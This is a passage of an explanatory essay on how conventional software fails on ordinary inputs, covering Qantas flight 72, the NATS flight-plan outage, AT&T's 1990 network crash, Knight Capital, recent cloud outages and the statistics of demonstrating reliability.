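Unit 1 had begun sending false data two minutes earlier. The autopilot disconnected, stall and overspeed warnings sounded, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings fluctuated. The crew could have prevented the dive only by switching off the air data from unit 1, but no message or procedure called for this. The ATSB thought it unreasonable to expect this of them, since what they knew about the aircraft gave them no reason to think these problems could affect the flight controls.

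The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about 2 seconds. Almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The aircraft lost 690 feet before climbing back to its cruising altitude.

Each flight control computer had two channels that checked each other and ran software written by different teams. The channels sampled the readings at slightly different moments, and after the first dive this timing difference caused a mismatch in the computer controlling the elevators. A second computer using the same algorithm took over and commanded a milder dive less than three minutes after the first. Separate programming gave no protection against the spikes because both teams had worked from the same specification.

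The false data and the dive had different causes. Unit 1 had probably attached the value of one quantity to the label of another. Investigators never found the trigger. They thought a software bug or radio interference was unlikely, and had too little evidence to say whether a high-energy particle had hit a chip. The flight control computers were working as designed when they accepted the spike.

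The A330 carried three units so that it could fly safely with a faulty one, and Airbus had assumed that the algorithm could cope with any failure of a single unit. That makes it harder to defend the boundary claim by arguing that a faulty instrument puts an aircraft outside its operating domain.

### A gap that arrived with a repair

Airbus introduced the gap while correcting a different fault. In December 1991, a test flight of the A340, which shares most of its systems with the A330, showed that the existing algorithm could reject a correct reading when the two sensors on the other side were temporarily wrong. Engineers redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second memory.

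Their safety assessment of the new version identified the right danger, a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. But it found only one possible cause, two units sending wrong data at the same time, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The engineers knew that single spikes occurred on many flights, but they had never seen a unit produce them repeatedly, and the unit manufacturer's analysis of possible failures did not mention this possibility.

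So no document stated the limit. Testing was unlikely to reveal it either, since nobody would have tried two spikes 1.2 seconds apart without already suspecting a problem. The ATSB thinks the engineers could probably have found it by systematically checking the possible inputs in each mode of the algorithm, especially when it switched modes. Doing this for a whole flight control system would be a large task, but it is reasonable for a small, critical part that has just changed.

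The accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours, which certification rules allowed for a failure of this severity. The same unit had sent false data for half an hour in 2006 without any reported effect on the flight path. As with the aircraft counters, people could avoid the danger once it was known. When another Qantas A330 had the same problem in December 2008, the crew had new instructions from Airbus and switched off the faulty air data within 28 seconds.

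### A flight plan with two places called DVL

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of all flight plans at NATS, the company that controls en-route air traffic over the UK. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) appointed an independent panel to investigate. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 people and cost £75 million to £100 million.

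The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that would cross the UK, and it complied with the international rules. A flight plan describes a route as a series of waypoints, which are named positions on the map, and the airways that connect them. Before the plan reached NATS, the European agency Eurocontrol added a list with many more waypoints, so the file contained both the airline's original route and the expanded list.

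NATS's software had to extract the UK part of the route. NATS (2023) described the procedure a week after the failure:

1. Find the points in the expanded list where the flight enters and leaves UK airspace.
2. Look for the entry point in the original route.
3. Look for the exit point in the original route, starting from the end.
4. If the exit point isn't there, try the next waypoint on the expanded list, and continue until one matches.

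The entry point, APSOV, was in the original route. The exit point, SITET, was not, which was perfectly normal, because airlines do not have to list exit points. This one had named an airway that passed through SITET. The software therefore moved on:

| Waypoint from the expanded list | In the original route? | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| SITET | No | Tried the next |
| ETRAT | No | Tried the next |
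| DVL (Deauville, France) | Yes, but as Devil's Lake, North Dakota | Accepted it as the exit |

The two places called DVL are about 4,000 nautical miles apart. The software placed the flight's exit from UK airspace over North Dakota, long before its entry. The next waypoint on the list, LGL, was in the original route and would presumably have produced a sensible result.

In its final report, NATS lists six conditions that the plan had to meet:

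- The route contained two waypoints with the same name.
- Both were outside UK airspace, one before it and one after it.
- One was close to the exit point.
- The earlier one appeared in the original route.
- The later one did not.
- The exit point did not appear in the original route either.

If any of these had been missing, the software would have processed the plan normally. It had handled more than 15 million plans in five years without all six occurring together.

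More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a name with another, so duplicates were expected. A design guide that NATS gave to the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, covered the condition that caused the failure, but the supplier's programmers accidentally left out the logic for it. Testers later ran over 400,000 flight plans through a revised version of the program, including some with duplicate names, but none with this combination.

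### Why one plan stopped both systems

When the software found that the exit came before the entry, it had no way to handle the error other than to raise a critical exception and disconnect itself. The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software, so it stopped too when it received the same plan. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. Frequentis Comsoft told the CAA panel that the backup was mainly there for hardware failures, but agreed that, with hindsight, the design should not have let the backup receive a plan that had just stopped the main system.

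Restarting the software didn't help, because the system that delivered the plans removed each one from its queue only after the software confirmed that it had processed it. The software stopped before sending the confirmation, so the same plan was still first in the queue after every restart. Engineers contacted the supplier about four hours after the failure, and its staff soon worked out how to isolate the plan. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, nearly six hours after it had stopped. Until then, staff typed in plans by hand at about 60 an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800 an hour in a busy period.

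NATS told the panel that the whole system stopped, instead of setting one plan aside, partly because the software could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. It said the software also could not pass the plan to staff, because the error had interrupted the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. The supplier added that the system must never lose a plan, since later messages may amend it. The panel was not persuaded, and concluded that the design should have isolated data that would otherwise stop the system.

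Later evidence supports the panel by showing that the system could have set the plan aside. In June 2024 a NATS engineer ran the same plan through the original 2018 version of the software. That version also lacked the logic for duplicate names, but a separate check detected the nonsensical result, and the software sent the plan to staff and continued processing the others. The supplier had dropped this check, without NATS knowing, when it rewrote the code in 2021.

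The rewrite also makes the record of 15 million plans weaker evidence that the system was reliable, because many of those plans went through a version that would not have stopped on this combination. The figure still shows how rare the combination was.

The limit was partly documented. The design guide described the condition, but it also described how the software should handle it, so anyone who read the guide would have thought the problem solved. Operators had no sign of trouble before the plan arrived. The system signalled its failure immediately, but the log did not clearly show that a single plan was responsible. The failure was well inside the apparent operating domain, because the plan was valid and processing valid plans was the system's only function.

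### Carrying on and stopping

The A330's computers acted on bad data, while the NATS software stopped. There were good reasons for each response. An aircraft needs continuous control, so its computers can't stop while an engineer investigates. NATS could stop processing flight plans because it had four hours of stored flight data, staff who could enter more, and the power to keep aircraft on the ground. NATS recorded no safety incident from the failure. If the software had instead sent controllers a wrong route, they might have misjudged where an aircraft was going.

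Neither carrying on nor stopping is safe in general. A program can safely carry on only if a wrong value can do little harm or something else will catch it in time. On flight 72, the false angle moved the elevators before anyone could intervene. Stopping is safe only if something else can take over. The guidance units on Ariane 5 also shut down when they detected an error, and nothing else on board could steer the launcher.

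In both cases the software could have set aside the doubtful input and continued with the rest. The A330 still had two good units, and Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it (ATSB, 2011). NATS had thousands of good flight plans and staff who could deal with a bad one. Its worry about a wider problem was reasonable, because a program that quietly sets aside plan after plan could leave controllers without the information they need. The software could address much of that worry by passing the first few bad plans to staff and stopping only if more kept arriving.

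## Routine updates and recovery steps that stopped live services: AT&T, Knight Capital and later outages

When the NATS software stopped, it took down only one other computer, its backup. But many live services run on dozens or thousands of machines that react to one another, so one machine's failure, or even its recovery, can make the next one fail. Engineers call this a cascading failure. The 2003 blackout ended in an electrical cascade, in which each line that shut off pushed more current onto the lines still working. Software failures can spread in much the same way, often starting with routine work such as a restart, an update or a changed setting.

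### How a recovering telephone exchange stopped its neighbours

For nine hours on 15 January 1990, about half of the calls on AT&T's long-distance network failed. AT&T carried over 70% of US long-distance traffic at the time. Its 114 computerised exchanges set up calls by sending each other short messages over a separate signalling network. In mid-December 1989, AT&T had loaded new software into the signalling processors of all 114 exchanges.

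Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, explained the failure to the trade magazine *Telephony*, and Neumann (1990), in *Cause of AT&T network failure*, passed the explanation on:

1. Equipment in the New York exchange developed a fault. The exchange ran its normal recovery routine, which took four to six seconds, and sent its neighbours a message that it was not accepting calls.
2. The routine worked, and New York began sending messages about new calls.
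3. When the first of these reached a neighbouring exchange, the neighbour began updating its records to show that New York was back in service.
4. A second call message from New York arrived before the update had finished. The neighbour's software tried to execute a meaningless instruction, and the neighbour shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem.
5. The neighbour recovered, began sending call messages of its own, and set off the same failure in other exchanges.

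The shutdown was a safety measure, but the recovery that followed it produced the very messages that made other exchanges fail.

The December update had made this possible by removing a step. Under the old software, a recovered exchange sent an explicit message that it was working, and neighbouring exchanges double-checked. The new software treated the exchange's first call message as the sign that it had recovered, which was quicker.

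According to the student paper *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), events instead began with a self-test showing that the New York exchange was near its load limit. Seese's version is probably more reliable because it came directly from AT&T. Either way, the exchange recovered as its designers intended.

### The misplaced break statement

The usual explanation for the fault is one misplaced word in a program written in the language C. This is a simplified version of the code in Burke's paper:

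```
switch (type of message) {
    case CALL_MESSAGE:
        if (sender is marked "out of service") {
            if (write buffer is empty)
                mark sender "in service";
            else
                break;      // the misplaced word
        }
        set up pointers to this message's data;
        break;
}
process the message's optional data;
```

A "switch" statement in C selects the code to run for each type of message (it has nothing to do with telephone switches). The word "break" ends the whole switch statement, although the programmer seems to have expected it to leave only an "if".

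If the processor was still busy with the first message, the write buffer was not empty, so the second message reached the misplaced "break". The program then skipped the line that sets up pointers to where the message's data is stored, went straight to the last line and overwrote other data. Error-checking software detected the damage and reset the processor.

This explanation is open to some doubt. The online outlet BTW Media points out that the original source code is not public, and that AT&T's technical account mentions only that closely spaced messages damaged data. An application note for a software-testing tool, *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, also shows a "break" inside an "if" inside a "switch", but in differently arranged code. The note argues that AT&T's testers never ran the faulty line, since they would probably have noticed the result. That is plausible, though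 the note also serves to promote the testing tool.

### Why the failure spread and how it ended

According to AT&T, the two messages had to arrive within a hundredth of a second of each other while the receiving processor was updating its records. Each exchange had a backup signalling processor, but it ran the same software, so another closely spaced pair of messages could stop it too.

Such a coincidence is rare for any one pair of exchanges, but each recovering exchange could affect many others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a recovering exchange sends two call messages a second, at random moments, to each of the other 113. The chance that a second message follows the first within a hundredth of a second is about 2%, so each recovery would cause about two failures among the 113 exchanges. Each of those exchanges would cause about two more when it recovered. With a third of the traffic,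 each recovery would cause fewer than one new failure on average, and the failures would eventually stop.

This sketch leaves out the backup processors, which made failures less likely, and the calls queued during each shutdown, which made them more likely. But it fits the way the failure ended. The standard recovery procedures did not work, and the network stabilised only after engineers suspended traffic on the backup signalling links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the processors. AT&T restored full service at 11:30 pm, removed the update the next day and reproduced the fault in a laboratory.

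AT&T counted the calls in a question-and-answer sheet, preserved in a collection of online messages from Tamkin, Donaldson and colleagues (1990):

| | Typical business day | 15 January 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls attempted | 110 million | 148 million |
| Calls completed | 80–85 million | 83 million |
| Calls not completed | 25–30 million | 65 million |

Some calls fail every day because the line is busy or the caller hangs up. Subtracting a typical day's failures leaves 35 to 40 million failed calls from the outage, while Burke gives more than 50 million. These are failed attempts, so a person who got through on the fifth try accounts for four of them.

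AT&T's earlier outages had been local or regional, with causes such as cut cables and natural disasters. This outage was the first to affect every exchange. The new software had passed laboratory tests and a month of live use, including the busy Christmas season.

Other telephone failures in the 1990s were similar. Time reported in 1991 that flaws in signalling software from another company, DSC Communications, had set off a series of regional outages. In April 1998 an AT&T data network failed during a firmware upgrade on one circuit card, and customers such as banks lost service for 6 to 26 hours, according to IEEE's *Frame relay outage causes disruption in AT&T network*. The engineers had considered the upgrade safe because no customers were connected to that switch.

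### Knight Capital and the eighth server

The AT&T exchanges failed because they all had the same fault. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because one of its eight servers had different software from the others. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described what happened in its order against the company, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

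The servers ran a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Until 2003 the program had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had bought or sold for each order. For an order of 1,000 shares sent out 100 at a time, the count would reach 1,000 after ten trades and Power Peg would stop.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counting function to an earlier place in the program, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. Nothing started Power Peg for the next seven years, but if anything had, it would have kept sending orders however many shares it had already traded.

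In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once started it, a yes-or-no marker on each order. Knight installed the new code a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed the eighth server. No one else checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

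The flag therefore started different code on different servers:

| | Before the update | Morning of 1 August | After the attempted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven servers | Power Peg | New code | Power Peg |
| Eighth server | Power Peg | Power Peg | Power Peg |

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 am, an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff. The emails named the program and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the opening, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived.

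When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders without a working count. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the program sending them. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

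Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts but couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected shares from several sources. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when engineers should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

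The engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, a natural step because the trouble had started the day that code went into use. But customers' orders still carried the flag, and without the new code it started Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. The company paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to an SEC press release (2013).

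Knight's procedures were poor enough that the failure could be blamed on management rather than software, but better managers would still have had to find a particular defect in code that nobody used or had any obvious reason to look at. The SEC thought that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure. It also criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to an earlier accident, in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million.

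### Identical machines and mismatched machines

Identical code makes a common-cause failure possible, as in AT&T's exchanges and on Ariane 5. If the versions differ, as they did on Knight's servers, machines may interpret the same message in different ways. A company that updates its machines gradually, to avoid giving them all a new fault at once, has to run mixed versions for a while.

Both updates also gave a new meaning to an existing signal. At AT&T, a call message now also meant that the sender was back in service. At Knight, a flag that used to start Power Peg now marked an order for the new programme. The messages were valid in both cases, so checking their format would not have caught the problem.

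Going back to the old software worked at AT&T but made things worse at Knight. AT&T returned all its exchanges to a program that had already handled the same kind of traffic. Knight put back old code while its customers kept sending orders marked for the new code. Returning to an earlier version is safe only if that version can handle what other systems now send it.

### Configuration data as part of the program

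The updates at AT&T and Knight changed code. Programs also read configuration data, values or rules stored outside the code, such as a spending limit or a list of suspicious file names. Companies can usually change this data more quickly than code, and they often test the changes less. But configuration data can determine which lines of a program run, so a new setting may be the first to trigger a fault that has been in the code for months.

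On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security software monitors Windows computers for signs of attack, sent out a file of new detection rules. One rule examined a 21st item of data, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the earlier rules and all the tests had accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software had never needed to read it. The software did not check the length of the list before reading from it, so the new rule made it read past the end, and Windows crashed. A separate checking program had approved the file because it was also written to expect 21 items.

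CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled 8.5 million computers, many of which needed a manual restart, and Shaw cites an estimate of more than $5 billion in damage. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the file as configuration data and "not code". The file was in a data format, but the software followed the rules in it much as a computer follows a program. CrowdStrike released new versions of its code in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but neither precaution applied to the rules. Shaw treats the case as an example of a general weakness, that data is "as important as code and less often validated".

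Releasing code in stages did not prevent Google's outage on 12 June 2025. The code added checks to Service Control, the system that decides whether to allow requests to Google Cloud. BTW Media reports that Google had introduced the code region by region from 29 May without any problem. The faulty part could run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the first such change contained blank fields and reached every region within seconds. The code had no error handling for a blank field, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same data and crashed again.

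The outage disrupted hundreds of Google services worldwide. Most regions were stable within two hours, but one large US region took longer because of the load from repeated requests, according to ilert, which sells incident-management software. Google's report, which the booking company Ventrata reproduced for its customers, says that a feature flag would have exposed the fault before release. A feature flag is a setting that lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects at a time. Feature flags are also configuration data and can cause failures themselves. On 19 May, less than four weeks earlier, a configuration change had mistakenly disabled one and disrupted other Google services for 8 hours and 42 minutes, as Google Cloud (2025) reported.

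The Amazon Web Services (AWS) failure on 19 October 2025 began in a program that changes configuration data automatically. It affected DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Computers find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that a planning program regularly decides which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of a second program, called enactors, update the directory. AWS runs three so that updates can continue if one fails.

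That night the enactors had a race condition, like the tasks in the Therac-25. One enactor checked that its plan was up to date, but then ran so late that it replaced a newer plan with its old one. Another enactor was deleting old plans at the time and deleted the one that had just come into use. This left DynamoDB's address in northern Virginia with an empty entry, as Mishra describes in *Technical Autopsy of the AWS US-EAST-1 Internal DNS Resolution Failure*. The database was running, but other programs could not find it.

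The errors in DynamoDB lasted just under three hours, but the whole disruption lasted fourteen and a half, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Customers had trouble starting new virtual machines and running programs on other AWS services, InfoQ (2025) reports. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

A month later, on 18 November, an oversized configuration file caused an outage at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The file listed the features, or measurements, that a learned model used to distinguish people from bots. Cloudflare traced the outage to a change in database permissions, which made a query return duplicate entries. The duplicates pushed the list past the software's limit of 200 features, and the program that handled web traffic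 stopped with an error. Cloudflare had not checked the file's size before sending it across its network, because its own systems had produced the file. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. The failure was in the conventional code that loaded the list of features, not in the learned model.

Telstra had a comparable failure in July 2026. As at AT&T, the trouble started when a machine returned to service. The machine sent out a wrong date, which spread because other machines accepted it, much as Google's regions accepted the blank fields.

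### What operators and customers could have known

No document would have warned operators of these limits. AT&T said nobody had predicted the combination of events in its network. Knight had no written procedure for installing code in the program that failed. At CrowdStrike, the relevant definition stated the wrong number of inputs, so anyone who consulted it would have approved the new rule. Cloudflare is the clearest exception, because its programmers had deliberately set the limit at 200 features, well above the roughly 60 that the model used.

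Knight had the best chance of anticipating its failure, with 97 emails and an hour and a half to read them. There was little warning in the other cases. AT&T's network managers monitored the network on a wall of 72 screens, but the first warnings appeared only once the failure was spreading. CrowdStrike's customers could not have protected themselves by delaying new versions of the software, because CrowdStrike sent the rules separately.

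Most of these failures were obvious as soon as they began. Windows computers crashed, calls did not go through, and Google's servers returned errors. The causes were harder to identify. Cloudflare's system sent out a new file every five minutes, and at first some of the files were good, so the service recovered and failed again several times. Staff suspected an attack.

Most of these faults did no harm when engineers first installed them. AT&T's new code ran for a month before the failure, Google's for two weeks and CrowdStrike's for nearly five months, so the updated systems had built up good records of their own. This weakens a possible defence of the boundary claim, that an update creates a new system and the record from before the update no longer counts. The defence has some merit, and it also applies to the Ariane software, which engineers moved to a new launcher.

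Restarts and updates are a normal part of running a live service. Machines break and need restarting, and a security product would soon be of little use without new rules. All of these failures therefore occurred inside the apparent operating domain. A CrowdStrike customer could have followed every instruction in the manual and still found its computers disabled on the morning of 19 July.

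## How often conventional software fails, and on which inputs

The failures described so far show that conventional software can fail on ordinary inputs, but not how often it does. To estimate the failure rate, engineers need to know which inputs make a program fail and how often those inputs occur.

The discard rule in the first section's thermostat compares the new reading with the last one it accepted. If we plot these two readings on separate axes, each from −10 °C to 40 °C, every possible input is a point in a square. Assuming the sensor is accurate, the program works in a diagonal band where the readings are within 5 degrees of each other, and fails in the triangles on either side. Each triangle is a failure region, a connected set of inputs on which a program gives the wrong result. The January evening when the hall dropped from 20 °C to 14 °C is a point near the middle of the square.

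The failure rate also depends on the operational profile, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs occur in real use. The thermostat takes 144 readings a day. As long as the family keeps the front door shut, no reading falls in a triangle and the thermostat never fails. If a teenager starts propping the door open once a week, the thermostat starts to fail about once in 1,000 readings, although nobody has touched the code. In general:

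chance of failure per use = total probability of all the inputs that lie in failure regions

For the Ariane guidance software, this total was practically zero on Ariane 4 trajectories and practically one on the trajectory of flight 501. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that the reliability of operating systems also differs greatly from one site to another. They add that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

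### The shapes of failure regions

Most programs have too many input variables to plot at once. A program that reads 20 numbers, for example, has a 20-dimensional input space. But researchers can plot a two-dimensional slice of that space by varying two inputs and holding the others fixed. Paul Ammann and John Knight of the University of Virginia did this for programs that process points on imaginary radar tracks, in a paper included in Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987).

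Ammann and Knight published slices through the input regions where two faults caused failures. The coordinates could range from −40 to 40, and the researchers varied them in steps of 0.2 for one fault and 0.000001 for the other. With the same number of steps, a picture at the finer spacing covers one 40-billionth of the area. At the resolution used, every point inside the edge of each region made the program fail. Ammann and Knight considered these slices typical of the programs.

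Ammann and Knight also measured how often a small change moved a failing input out of its failure region. They took inputs that had caused a failure, moved every radar point a short distance in a random direction, and ran the program again. For four of the seven faults, a move of 0.001 eliminated practically all the failures. For the fault with the larger region in the published slices, a move of 0.1 eliminated only 13% of them. They hoped to make systems safer by rerunning a program on slightly altered data. Their results are less encouraging for testers, because a program may pass a test on an input very close to one that makes it fail.

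In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Peter Bishop reports similar regions in two programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. All 30 faults filled connected regions, many of them angular and elongated. He suggests that typical causes include a misplaced or missing boundary between two calculations, a wrong value in a table, and too little precision in a calculation.

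Many failure regions therefore have sharp edges, and some begin where a program switches from one calculation to another. But those switching points can lie anywhere among the permitted inputs, and a user can't see them without reading the code. One of Bishop's faults had the opposite pattern to the one the boundary claim predicts, causing failures only away from the upper and lower limits. The program had to give a warning whenever any input was out of range, and the fault corrupted one part of that check. Near the limits, another part of the check correctly gave the warning, which hid the mistake.

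Bishop concedes that the reactor programs were fairly simple and that many of the faults were large ones found during development. The faults that remain in finished software are probably smaller and harder to find.

Bishop's experiments also show why a long run without a failure can be misleading. In most control systems the inputs change gradually, so the program stays in one part of its input space for a while. In his simulations, the chance of failure fell as the time since the last failure grew, because the inputs had drifted away from the failure region. Faster input changes shortened the time between failures. He writes that this could mean software is more likely to fail when outside conditions are changing rapidly, which is when people need it most.

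### Faults that take thousands of years to appear

In 1984 Ed Adams of IBM published a study of the failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used software products. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce his data. Adams sorted the faults by how long a user would run the product, on average, before meeting each one. These are the averages for the nine products:

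| Average running time before a user meets the fault | Share of faults | Share of the failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column follows from the other two. Dividing each share of faults by the running time gives 33.4 / 5,000 = 0.0067 for the first row and 0.4 / 1.58 = 0.25 for the last, so the last group causes nearly 40 times as many failures as the first. The two most frequent groups contain 1.4% of the faults but cause more than half of all failures, while the two rarest contain over 60% of the faults and cause less than 3% of failures. The pattern was nearly the same for all nine products.

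Cobb and Mills conclude that testers should choose inputs according to the operational profile instead of trying to run every path through the code. They calculate that this is about 21 times more effective at increasing the average time between failures. This suits a manufacturer that wants fewer complaints, but it leaves most of the rare faults in the product.

Rare faults matter more when a product has many users. If 5,000 customers run a program continuously, a fault that each would meet on average once every 5,000 years causes about one failure a year among them. A program with 100 such faults would produce about 100 failures a year, and at first nearly all of them would be new to both the manufacturer and the customer.

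Adams could count only reported faults, so his data probably understate the number of very rare ones. He also found that programmers had introduced the causes of most failures while trying to correct other failures. The gap in the A330's angle-of-attack filter was introduced in the same way.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The radar programs that Ammann and Knight studied came from an experiment that Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. The experiment tested N-version programming, in which separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification and a voting mechanism chooses the majority answer. The benefit depends largely on whether the versions fail independently, as with the two guidance units on Ariane 5.

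Students at two universities wrote and tested 27 versions of the program. The researchers checked each version on 200 typical inputs to make sure it was fit for the experiment, then ran it on a million more. They generated the million inputs at random to match what Boeing staff considered a realistic operational profile.

Twenty-one of the 27 versions failed at least once, and the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input, or about one in 1,400. Knight and Leveson did not design the experiment to test the boundary claim, but it is useful evidence because its inputs were a random sample of expected use, whereas famous accidents are a selected sample.

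The versions also failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, give an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three. A single version failed at an average rate of 0.0007, and a group of three contains three pairs that could fail together, so independent failures would have given a group rate of about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015, roughly 27 times lower. With voting, a group of three still failed about 17 times less often than a single version, but with independent failures the improvement would have been nearly 500 times.

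Littlewood and Strigini offer an explanation for why separately written versions of a program fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably one of the hard ones, so another version is more likely than usual to fail on it too. The programmers needn't have copied one another or made identical mistakes. Knight and Leveson found that even faults in unrelated parts of two programs could cause failures on the same input.

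### The dispute over the experiment

The result cast doubt on a method that engineers already used or planned to use in aircraft. The method's best-known advocate, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual development process and student programmers, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

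Knight and Leveson replied that the thing to count was failures on the same input rather than identical faults, because a voting mechanism compares the versions' outputs. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for such failures. The 200 inputs were an entrance check for the experiment, in addition to the programmers' own testing. Knight and Leveson's versions also had lower failure rates than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published such figures. They agreed that their procedures would not be good enough for software on which lives depend, and said they had never claimed otherwise.

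This is Knight and Leveson's account of the dispute, but it includes evidence that is hard for the critics to dismiss. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 program versions on 921,000 inputs and also found that the failures were not independent. The versions were written at four universities by a method closely related to the UCLA one.

The critics were right that programs failing once in 1,400 inputs are far less reliable than aircraft software. Repeating the experiment with much better programs cannot settle the matter, because their joint failures would be too rare to observe.

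### The limits of a clean record

Suppose a program has the same small chance p of failing each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of n uses without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often look for the value that would make such a record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is very close to e^(−pn). So pn = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, and

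p ≈ 3/n

After n uses without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the chance of failure per use is below 3/n. The clean record alone does not justify a stronger claim. Several systems from earlier sections had records that sounded impressive before they failed:

| System | Record before the failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 at Tyler | 500 patients | 1 in 167 patients |
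| XA/21 alarm software | 3 million hours | 1 in 1 million hours |
| NATS flight-plan software | 15 million plans | 1 in 5 million plans |

If 100 control rooms run the XA/21 around the clock, that is about 880,000 hours a year, so the bound allows nearly one failure a year. NATS handled about 3 million plans a year, so its bound allows a failure every 20 months. Even that bound is generous to NATS, given the 2021 rewrite.

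The most commonly quoted requirement for critical systems in passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10^−9 per hour). Littlewood and Strigini note that this figure formally excludes software faults. They also show that it is not excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. To demonstrate such a rate by testing, engineers would need 3 billion hours (3 / 10^−9) without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

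Two engineers at NASA looked for ways around this limit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter:

- **Testing many copies at once.** With ten copies, engineers would wait about 114,000 years on average to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure is still too few for a good estimate.
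- **Extrapolating from the rate of debugging.** Programs fail less often as programmers remove faults, and statistical models can project the trend. Butler and Finelli applied one to six experimental programs and assumed that the trend would continue indefinitely. Finding just the last fault that had to go would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.
- **Combining several versions.** Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent. They would then calculate a failure rate hundreds of times lower than the true one.
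- **Testing faster than real time.** This works for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the test would last about 16 months. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is little time to save.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by calculating how far a system's record should be trusted. For someone who starts with no opinion about its reliability, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of a failure within the next ten hours is about 1%.

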